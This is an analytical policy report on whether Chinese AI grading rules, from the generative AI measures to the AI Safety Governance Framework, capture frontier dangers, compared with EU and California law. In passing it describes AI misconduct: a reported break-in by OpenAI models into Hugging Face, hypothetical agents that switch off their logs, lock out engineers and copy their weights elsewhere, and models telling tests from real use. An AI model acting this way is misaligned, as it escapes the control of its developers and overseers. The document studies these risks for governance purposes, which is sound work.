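# Does Any Chinese AI Risk Tier Capture Frontier or Catastrophic Capability?

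## What a capability tier is and how Chinese AI rules are made

Chinese regulators sort artificial intelligence first by type, then by level of risk or importance, a method they call classification and grading (分类分级). They used it on computer networks and data before applying it to AI. Each level, or tier, is meant to determine how strictly the authorities treat a system, so a chatbot that recommends restaurants faces lighter requirements than software that helps run a power grid.

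That example is a case of application-based grading, in which the setting, the task, the scale of use and the likely harm determine the tier. A capability trigger is a condition that places a model in a tier because of what it can do, whatever anyone uses it for. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would meet such a condition even if its owner sold it only as a homework tutor. The difference matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

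It matters because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone deploys it in a sensitive setting. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, draws attention to a detail in OpenAI's technical report on the break-in: the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. No bank or hospital had deployed it. A scheme that waits for a deployment setting before it assigns a grade would have had nothing to grade. (The episode is weaker evidence that a capability tier would have helped. The European Union already had one in its statute book that month, although its regulators could not yet enforce it.)

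### Three dangerous capabilities

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers might switch off the logs of its own actions and lock out the engineers who try to stop it. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for this outcome: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

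Other definitions set a lower threshold. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions and found that they differ on several points, including whether loss of control must be permanent. They propose three degrees: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control that ends in human extinction. A regulator who uses "loss of control" to define a tier without choosing among these degrees leaves the tier's lower threshold undefined.

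Self-replication means that a model copies itself to another machine and keeps running there without permission. For example, an agent with access to its developer's files might rent a cloud server, copy its weights there (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and start a second copy, which would keep running after the developer shut down the first. Policy texts often mention self-replication alongside loss of control because it is one way people could lose control of a model.

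Weapons uplift is help from a model that makes it materially easier to build or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. For example, a person with little training who cannot get a pathogen to grow might describe the failed attempt to a chatbot and receive the correction an experienced microbiologist would give. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to such novices. There is less evidence on how much models help. Controlled studies suggest they provide substantially more assistance than the internet alone, but Bengio and colleagues call for larger studies, and experts still dispute whether the main beneficiaries are novices or people who already have the skills.

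Loss of control depends more on setting than weapons uplift does. The deployment environment is one of the three conditions for loss of control. Stix and colleagues focus their practical advice on where a system runs, what resources it can reach and what permissions it holds, because too little is known about its capabilities and propensities. Grading by application can therefore take account of some of the conditions that lead to loss of control. It is much less useful for weapons uplift, since the person seeking help may need only an ordinary chat window.

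### Four questions to put to any tier

Grading schemes can look alike and work quite differently. Four questions bring the differences out.

1. **What is graded, the model or the application?** A model is the trained system itself. An application is a product or service that someone builds on it, and thousands of applications can share one model.
2. **What raises the grade: capability, or setting, scale and harm?** A document may name loss of control in a list of risks and still assign its levels by counting users. Only a condition that moves a system from one level to another is a trigger.
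3. **Does the grade apply before or after release?** A grade that begins with public launch comes too late for a model that does its damage in the laboratory.
4. **What duty follows, and does it bind?** A top tier may bring a licence requirement, a recommendation or nothing at all.

### What a capability trigger looks like in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities when training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of part of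 the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The same recital also lets a model's reach in the European market count, so capability is not the only criterion.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, and may argue in the same notice that the model does not belong in the class. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers can foresee this because they plan training and allocate computing power in advance. It is less certain how the rules apply to models that never leave the company, though Andrš argues that developers cannot assume these models fall outside the Act.

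Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

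The AI Act also classifies AI systems by how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers is high-risk even if the model inside it is modest. The model class came into force first. 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that amendments have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

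California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* contrasts it with risk-based laws that affect downstream deployment, because SB 53 applies during development. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* puts the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have heavier duties and must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. MultiState (2025) summarises the "catastrophic risks" as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The statute's definition ties that harm to particular conduct, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and, as quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, a model "evading the control of its frontier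 developer or user".

Most of SB 53's duties took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has since adopted a similar law, and Republicans in Congress have been trying to override such state laws with a federal one.

Neither number measures capability. Both measure training computation, a proxy that a regulator can check easily and a developer can predict. In Europe, a model above the threshold is presumed to meet a capability standard, though its provider may contest this. In California, the threshold determines which developers SB 53 covers, and the law then leaves each large developer to write its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Training computation is also becoming a less reliable proxy. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, and Article 51 requires the Commission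 to adjust its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. Direct testing is unreliable too, because models now commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Anyone drafting a capability trigger, in Brussels or Beijing, therefore has to rely on a rough proxy, unreliable tests, or a combination of the two.

### The ladder of Chinese instruments

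Chinese grading schemes appear in documents of very different rank, and a document's rank largely determines whether the duties in it are binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and writes most AI safety standards.

| Instrument | Who issues it | How far it binds | Example |
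|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Fully; can carry heavy penalties | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | CAC or another ministry, often several jointly | Fully within its subject, but below laws and State Council regulations | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Fully, on technical requirements | Labelling of AI-generated content |
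| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration; TC260 drafts those on AI security | Voluntary in itself | The 2026 draft on grading AI applications, once final |
| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Advisory | The January 2026 guide on AI application security |
| Framework | TC260 with the national computer emergency response centre | Advisory and general | The AI Safety Governance Framework |
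| Scholars' draft law | Teams at universities and research institutes | No force | Model texts for a future AI law |

Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws and above departmental rules. A ministry needs a basis in higher law before it can impose new obligations, and the only penalties it can create by itself are warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A strict duty for dangerous models, such as a requirement to hold a licence, with serious punishment for training without one, would therefore normally need a law or a State Council regulation.

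Non-binding texts can also develop into binding ones. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the Framework to the AI risk guidance of the US standards agency NIST, which is also non-binding, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. The record so far supports them. Four months after the first Framework's release, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the year. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared in September 2025, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risk, and the draft came out for comment in July 2026. A non-binding tier may therefore be an early version of a binding one, but it may also remain non-binding, and its present wording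 is the only safe guide to what it covers.

A recommended standard can carry force in practice while remaining voluntary. Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity state duties in general terms, so officials need something more exact to judge whether a company has met them. According to China Briefing, a business advisory publication, regulators often use the recommended standard as their technical benchmark. A company can depart from the standard without breaking a rule, but it must then persuade the regulator that it has complied with the law in some other way. If it fails, it faces the law's penalties, which for mishandling personal information reach RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

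TC260 issued its security requirements for generative AI services in early 2024 as a non-binding technical document, but regulators used them as the checklist for the assessments that providers had to submit. In 2025 the requirements became a recommended national standard. Purchasing can also give a standard practical force. China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises and regulated industries to write the new grading standard into their tenders before any law requires it, and says later filing, assessment or licensing duties could be tied to its tiers.

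### Where classification and grading comes from

The older of the two models is the multi-level protection scheme for networks (等级保护). It began with a 1994 State Council regulation and became a general legal duty under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017. Network operators assign each network to one of five levels according to who would suffer, and how badly, if it failed or an attacker damaged it. The levels range from one, for limited harm to individuals or organisations, to five, for exceptionally grave harm to national security. Duties increase with the level. Operators must register networks with the police from level two and also submit them to regular outside assessment from level three.

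The Data Security Law of 2021 applied the idea to data, grading it by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. Those who handle "important data" must appoint a person responsible for its security and carry out regular risk assessments. Stricter rules protect "core data", which bears on national security and the lifelines of the economy.

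Both schemes measure consequences for other people, regardless of how fast a network's processors are or how sophisticated a database's software is. That was reasonable for things that do nothing until someone uses or attacks them, and it gave Chinese officials two decades of practice in asking about setting and harm. AI fits the pattern less well, because some of the danger lies in what the system itself can do. The drafters of Version 2.0 of the Framework seem to have noticed this. As Sheehan and Singer describe it, that version grades by the nature and scale of the application and also by the "level of intelligence" (智能化水平), a factor that the schemes for networks and data lack. If the official tiers contain a capability trigger, that factor is the most likely place to find it.

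### No comprehensive AI law yet

China has no single national AI statute that could set such a trigger at the highest level of law. According to China Briefing, the government dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and targeted rules. The State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature committed to less. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, and none is an AI law. It puts AI's "healthy development" among preparatory projects, in the same clause as farm support and online violence. The bodies concerned are to continue research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review "depending on circumstances"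 (视情).

The latest official statement is more supportive of AI legislation but gives no date. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, along with safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends the slow route in an interview in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). Zhi argues that sector-by-sector rules suit a technology with such varied uses, and that a unified law drafted too early could end up as empty principles. Zhi does, however, want the existing systems of algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment moved in due course from departmental rules to a higher level of law, to give them more authority. For now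 they remain departmental rules, and they impose most of the binding duties a Chinese AI developer faces before launching a service.

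## Rules in force: filing, security assessment and ethics review

The oldest of these rules, issued by the CAC and three other agencies, took effect in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It covers algorithmic recommendation, the software that picks which video, search result or product a person sees next. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, lists personalised feeds, ranking, filtering and dispatch systems as covered, along with tools that generate content.

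Article 23 of the provisions brought classification and grading into AI regulation. It directs regulators to grade providers by an open-ended list of factors: the service's "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data the algorithm handles, and how far the service intervenes in users' behaviour. These factors describe a service and its audience. A recommendation engine that became far more sophisticated would keep its grade unless it also gained users, handled more important data or intervened more in users' behaviour.

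The article sets no levels, and the public opinion factor matters most in practice. Under Article 24, a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力) must file details of its algorithm, with a self-assessment, within ten working days of starting the service. Article 27 also requires a security assessment.

The word "capability" (能力) in that phrase refers to a service's ability to mobilize the public, not its technical power. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had already defined it in a 2018 regulation on internet services, which covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and anything else that gives the public a channel for opinion or can rouse people to a particular action. Technical sophistication is not part of the test, so the ability to write working malware would not by itself bring a model within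 the definition.

Rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated voices, faces, text and video) followed in January 2023. According to Han Kun, they extend the filing duty to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the tools behind a service. The duty therefore reaches firms closer to the model, but the condition is still influence over the public.

### Generative AI and the exemption for research

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, endorse classification and grading in general terms. Article 17 requires anyone who provides a generative AI service with the familiar "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm. Companies and regulators assume that a chatbot open to everyone meets this condition, and providers normally complete both steps before launch.

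Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese counterpart of the internal OpenAI model in the Hugging Face break-in would have needed no filing or security assessment under these measures, however capable it was.

Some influential Chinese experts regard the exemption as a strength. They include the lead drafters of two scholarly model laws and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, who co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science*. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the safety organisation Concordia AI, they argue that China helps innovation by regulating service providers but not research or the open release of models. They also concede that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and suggest more caution with frontier models, but the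 rules in force do not exclude frontier models from the exemption.

### What the security assessment tests

The Interim Measures require an assessment but don't describe how to conduct it. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, assessments under Article 17 were at first based on TC260-003, a technical document TC260 issued in early 2024. Since 1 November 2025 they have been based on the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the standard's full text. The standard "primarily targets" services that can shape opinion or mobilise the public, the same criterion that triggers an assessment under the Interim Measures. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

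An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, and update it at least monthly.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
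| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure in demanding services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The tester asks the model at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank. People check the answers in one round, and software (keyword lists or classifiers) checks them in another. In each round, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

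Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, drawn from the 17 risks under core values and discrimination, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% in this second test, so a provider cannot pass with a model that refuses every question about politics.

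Training data must also meet numerical thresholds. A provider must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of items must be acceptable in a manual check of 4,000, and at least 98% in a software check of a larger sample.

These numbers can show a regulator whether a chatbot is generally well behaved, but they would be a poor guide to rare and severe dangers. If a risk has the minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, about ten of them would turn up in a sample of 1,000. A model that failed all ten and nothing else would score 99%, even though, for weapons uplift, a single correct answer to the right person may be enough to cause harm. For ordinary content, the 90% threshold is stricter than it looks, because it applies to the model's raw output, before the service's own filters remove anything.

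A careful provider might well include a question about nerve agents in its question bank, since "endangering national security" and "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" are broad headings, but the standard does not require it to. Nor does the standard require providers to give a model tools and watch whether it tries to copy itself, since every content test examines an answer to a question. Under the refusal rule, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously seek illegal content, and must answer all the others. A novice who asks about growing a pathogen one innocuous step at a time would therefore mostly be asking questions the model must answer.

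The standard bases its requirements for extra protection on where a service is used. Services for critical infrastructure, public security, automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling or finance need safeguards that match the risk and the scenario. CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive industry.

### The lost sentence on self-replication and weapons

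The 2024 document did mention dangerous capabilities. Its general provisions, as translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), require providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. Providers must "exercise caution toward AI that may have the ability to deceive humans", or to replicate or modify itself, and pay attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

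This sentence comes close to listing the dangers a capability trigger would need, and it is worded as a requirement. TC260-003 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and this sentence uses "shall". But it appears in Chapter 4, and the security assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. A provider could therefore report that it "fully met" the requirements without checking whether its model could deceive anyone. The sentence also sets no test, threshold or consequence, and the document was not binding on its own, so every model stayed in the same regulatory position.

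The national standard dropped even this mention of long-term risks. TC260 released TC260-003 on 29 February 2024 and a draft of the standard eleven weeks later, on 17 May. The draft (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024) replaces the old general provisions with an overview of problems that services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final standard of 2025 does not restore the long-term risks, although it adds material on checking models for hidden backdoors and on models that run on a phone.

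The drafters may have wanted a standard that an assessor can verify line by line, which is hard to do with a duty to be cautious. They may also have planned to cover the subject elsewhere, since TC260 published the first version of the Framework that September. Either way, deleting the sentence removed little enforceable protection. But it also removed the only mention of self-replication in the documents behind China's security assessment, which would have been an obvious basis for a future test.

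### Companion chatbots

The newest service rule addresses a different feature of AI, its ability to form a bond with the user. The CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like interactive services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final text covers only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and excludes tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. Han Kun, in a separate note, identifies the central concern as "human-like inducement" (拟人化诱导), meaning that a machine with a personality may draw people into dependence or manipulate them.

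Because of that concern, providers must step in when a user seems at risk, for instance of suicide, and notify a guardian or emergency contact. They need a parent's consent for users under 14 and may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member.

The December 2025 draft would have required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. AI Safety in China compares the draft with the final rule and does not list this threshold among the provisions that the CAC dropped or softened. That is weak evidence that the threshold survived, because the comparison covers only selected changes. Whether it survived matters for companies, but less for the question of capability, because a user count measures reach. A modest model with an appealing persona could pass the threshold long before a far more capable coding agent, which would probably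 fall outside the rule altogether as a productivity tool.

### Ethics review

Unlike the rules discussed so far, ethics review applies to models still in the laboratory, which makes it the closest thing to a binding capability tier in Chinese regulation.

China's ethics review rules began as rules for all of science. The *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), trial measures that the Ministry of Science and Technology issued with nine other bodies, cover research on people and animals and other work that may endanger health, the environment or public order. They already required AI institutions to set up an ethics committee if their research involved sensitive areas.

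The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies have now issued ethics review measures specific to AI. The final text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), is dated 20 March 2026, became public in early April and took effect on issue. It applies to AI research and development in China that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, even if the work never reaches the public. An earlier draft asked institutions to set up committees only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China reports that the final version dropped those words.

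The procedure is much like that of a hospital's research ethics board. The project leader applies to the institution's own committee, describing the algorithm, data, test methods and expected uses, and including a risk assessment and an emergency plan. In an ordinary case, at least five members meet and, within 30 days or longer if the case is complex, approve the project, return it for changes and another review, or refuse it. Two members are enough for projects with no more risk than daily life. An institution whose committee cannot do the review must use an outside service centre.

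The committee must consider whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the basic operation of a model or system, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. It must also consider whether the system will hold up in extreme situations and whether the developer has a plan for monitoring it. A Chinese developer therefore has to answer questions about human control during development, which is more than the security assessment requires. The review's weakness is that the committee belongs to the developer and the measures don't specify any capability at which it must refuse a project.

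Some projects need a second review by outside experts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026), in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, its official explanation of the measures, gives the list. It covers the development of:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
- algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
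- automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy, for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

On the most natural reading, autonomy alone does not put a system on the list. The entry on autonomy covers highly autonomous systems that the developer intends for (面向) a setting that carries risk. That includes software that adjusts insulin doses or drives a lorry without supervision, but not a research agent that can work unattended for a week, write its own tools and rent its own servers, unless its developer intends it for such a setting. Geopolitechs omits the setting when its introduction shortens the entry to "highly automated decision-making", although its translation of the list includes it.

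The entry could be read more broadly, though the narrower reading seems stronger. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, as CSET's translators point out in their notes on the generative AI standard, so a company network that an agent could compromise might count as a risky setting. A general-purpose model will also end up in hospitals and factories whether or not its developer had them in mind. But if every network and every possible later use counted, nearly all agents would qualify, and the words about settings would be redundant. The narrower reading also fits the application form, on which applicants give the "expected" fields of use. Even a developer who accepted the broad reading would not know which agents were covered, because the measures do not define a "high degree of autonomy".

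The entry on public opinion is the closest any binding Chinese rule comes in form to a capability trigger. It applies to a model's development, before release, because of the model's capacity for political influence. The drafters were evidently able to write a rule triggered by capability.

The list's three entries repeat the AI entries in the general list of 2023, which also includes biological research such as the synthesis of new species with major effects on human health or the environment. The biological entry covers research based on what it could produce, regardless of where it will be used. MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology may adjust the AI list whenever they see the need. Adding an entry for models that can replicate themselves or help make weapons would require no new law and is probably China's quickest way to create a binding capability trigger, but the ministries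 did not add one in 2026.

For a project on the list, a provincial authority or a ministry convenes experts to check the first review and reply within 30 days. The institution's committee then makes its final decision in line with their opinion and registers the project on a national platform. It also reviews the project again at least every six months (the norm for other projects is twelve).

Under Article 26, an activity may skip expert review if it already goes through filing, registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if that process takes ethical requirements into account. MIIT presents this exemption as a way to reduce paperwork. For a public chatbot, the content tests described above could replace expert review.

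Enforcement is hard to judge so soon. The measures set no penalties and refer violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the law on scientific and technological progress and other legislation, so a developer who skips the review faces penalties only where one of those laws applies. In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot in the provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones to work out how to run reviews in practice, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Two state-backed institutes plan supporting standards, including one on assessing ethical risk. These standards could also include a capability threshold, though only as guidance to the committees.

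### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

One higher-ranking law, the Cybersecurity Law, now mentions AI by name. The legislature amended it on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, to add Article 20 on AI. Under this article, the state is to support AI research, training data and computing power; improve ethical norms; strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision; and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity.

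These duties fall on the state. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers. It requires no licence, test or report, and it sets up no tiers. But it gives ministries a provision of national law to cite when they write later rules on risk assessment.

### The four questions applied

| Rule | What is graded? | What raises the grade? | Before or after release? | What duty follows, and does it bind? |
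|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions (2022) | The service and its provider | Influence on the public; also content, users, data and effect on behaviour | Filing within ten working days after launch | Filing and security assessment; binding |
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | The service, through tests on its model | Influence on the public | In practice before launch; research is exempt | Filing and security assessment; binding, with a voluntary standard as the yardstick |
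| Human-like interactive AI (2026) | The service | Continuous emotional interaction; user numbers in the draft | Mainly during operation | Intervention in crises, protection of minors; binding |
| AI ethics measures, ordinary review (2026) | The research or development project | Possible ethical risk | Before and during development | Committee approval; binding, with penalties only through other laws |
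| AI ethics measures, expert review (2026) | The project, including work on models | Merging with humans, influence on opinion, or autonomy in a risky setting | Before and during development | A second review by outside experts; binding, but Article 26 may waive it |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | Nothing | Nothing | Neither | General tasks for the state; none for developers |

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai trains a general-purpose language model that, in an internal test, copies itself to another server. The laboratory has no plans to release it. The 2022 provisions, the Interim Measures and the rule on companions do not apply. The ethics measures probably apply. They require the project leader to report a change in ethical risk to the laboratory's own committee, which can suspend the work.

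Outside experts would review the project only if it were on the list. It might well be, because a model that writes fluently can sway opinion. The review would then be triggered by the model's persuasiveness, not by its ability to copy itself. If the laboratory later turned the model into a public chatbot, it could invoke Article 26, leaving only the test that covers 31 content risks and has a pass mark of 90%.

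## The five risk levels in the AI Safety Governance Framework

In May 2024, TC260 dropped self-replication and weapons from its security requirements for chatbots. On 9 September, it brought them back in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a general guide to the dangers of AI and what developers, companies, officials and users should do about them. TC260 has published a new version during China's National Cybersecurity Week every September since.

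Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which followed the second version, portrays the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy without rushing out more binding rules. (The CAC did issue binding rules on companion chatbots in 2026, so the updates have not replaced regulation altogether.)

No version of the Framework is legally binding, but it is the source of the five risk levels, which a draft national standard now turns into a grading method. It also describes dangerous capabilities in far more detail than any of the binding rules. The list of dangers and the grading scheme have both grown since 2024, but in separate parts of the document. The Framework has a capability tier only if the grading scheme uses the listed dangerous capabilities to assign risk levels.

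### Version 1.0: a list of risks and a threshold without a number

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024) sorts risks by source. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as opaque reasoning, poisoned training data or flawed chips. Application risks arise from use and fall into four domains: cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. Most entries concern everyday problems, such as staff who paste business secrets into a chatbot or fake faces that fool a recognition system.

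A few entries cover much worse outcomes. One, on dual-use technology (knowledge with both civilian and military uses), includes the risk of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This describes weapons uplift without using the term. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, while a separate entry covers more ordinary cyberattacks, from password cracking to phishing. The last entry in the list concerns the possibility that future AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people. The framework places this risk under ethics, next to discrimination and changing attitudes to work and education.

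TC260's proposed measures fit the weapons entry best. It says developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, and it calls for better ways to trace the end use of AI systems so that nobody uses them to manufacture weapons of mass destruction. AI that tries to seize control gets less attention. The two technical measures listed against ethical risks are filtering to prevent discrimination and emergency controls for AI in "key sectors", such as government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety. The emergency controls are the closest measure to an off switch, but because they apply only in those sectors, they probably wouldn't cover a model that copies itself inside a laboratory.

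The AI Safety Governance Framework covers grading in a single paragraph, under a heading about managing AI applications. TC260 proposes classifying and grading AI systems by their "features, functions, and application scenarios" and basing testing on the resulting risk levels. It doesn't specify how many levels there should be or what would separate them.

The same paragraph calls for the registration of AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", or that operate in specific industries. This is a capability trigger, because a sufficiently powerful system would have to register even outside those industries. It would also need safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. The binding rules contain no trigger this general, since the expert ethics review applies only to particular kinds of project.

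The trigger was unusable as written because TC260 gave no number, named no authority to keep the register and set no penalty for failing to register. "Computing capacity" could mean the computation used in training, as in the European and Californian laws, or the hardware on which the finished system runs. "Reasoning capacity" is closer to what a capability tier needs, but measuring it would require an agreed test. Crossing the threshold would also require registration without raising a model's risk level. Still, the sentence shows that in 2024 the drafters were willing to treat capability as a sufficient reason for oversight.

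### Version 2.0: five levels and three factors

The second version came out on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting. In Geopolitechs' translation, the official announcement describes the work on grading only as "exploring risk grading methods".

Much of the revision was practical. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as a shift from a static list of risks to a method for governing AI over its full life cycle. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures arranged by stage, including version rollback during development, checks on third-party tools before deployment, and logs during operation. The revision also added a third family of risks, called derivative risks, which covers wider effects on society such as job losses and energy use.

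The grading scheme was the other large addition. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the first version had introduced only the concept of grading AI systems, while the second grades AI risks. It has five levels: low, general, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the level:

- **Application scenario** is the setting and the task. The same language model poses one risk when it suggests recipes and another when it summarises patient records for a surgeon.
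- **Intelligence level** refers to how capable or autonomous the system is. A program that drafts an email for a person to check would rank below an agent that reads the inbox, decides what to answer and sends the replies.
- **Application scale** is how widely people use the system. An error that misleads a few dozen users of a pilot project could mislead millions after a national launch.

Of the three factors, only intelligence level describes the AI itself. It is also the one factor missing from the older schemes for networks and data.

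The move from grading systems to grading risks means that a model used in both a school and a hospital can have two grades, because the risk differs between them. That suits a regulator who wants to avoid burdening the school with the hospital's rules. It works less well for a danger that is present wherever the model is used, such as the ability to talk a novice through growing a pathogen.

The names of the levels describe how severe a harm is. The top level, "extremely serious," would include a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice, but covering catastrophic harm does not by itself make it a capability tier.

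### Existential risks enter policy

The second version also covered catastrophic risks in more detail. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The drafters feared that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them to answer. They also worried that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models.

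For loss of control over AI itself, version 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first among its principles and calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision.

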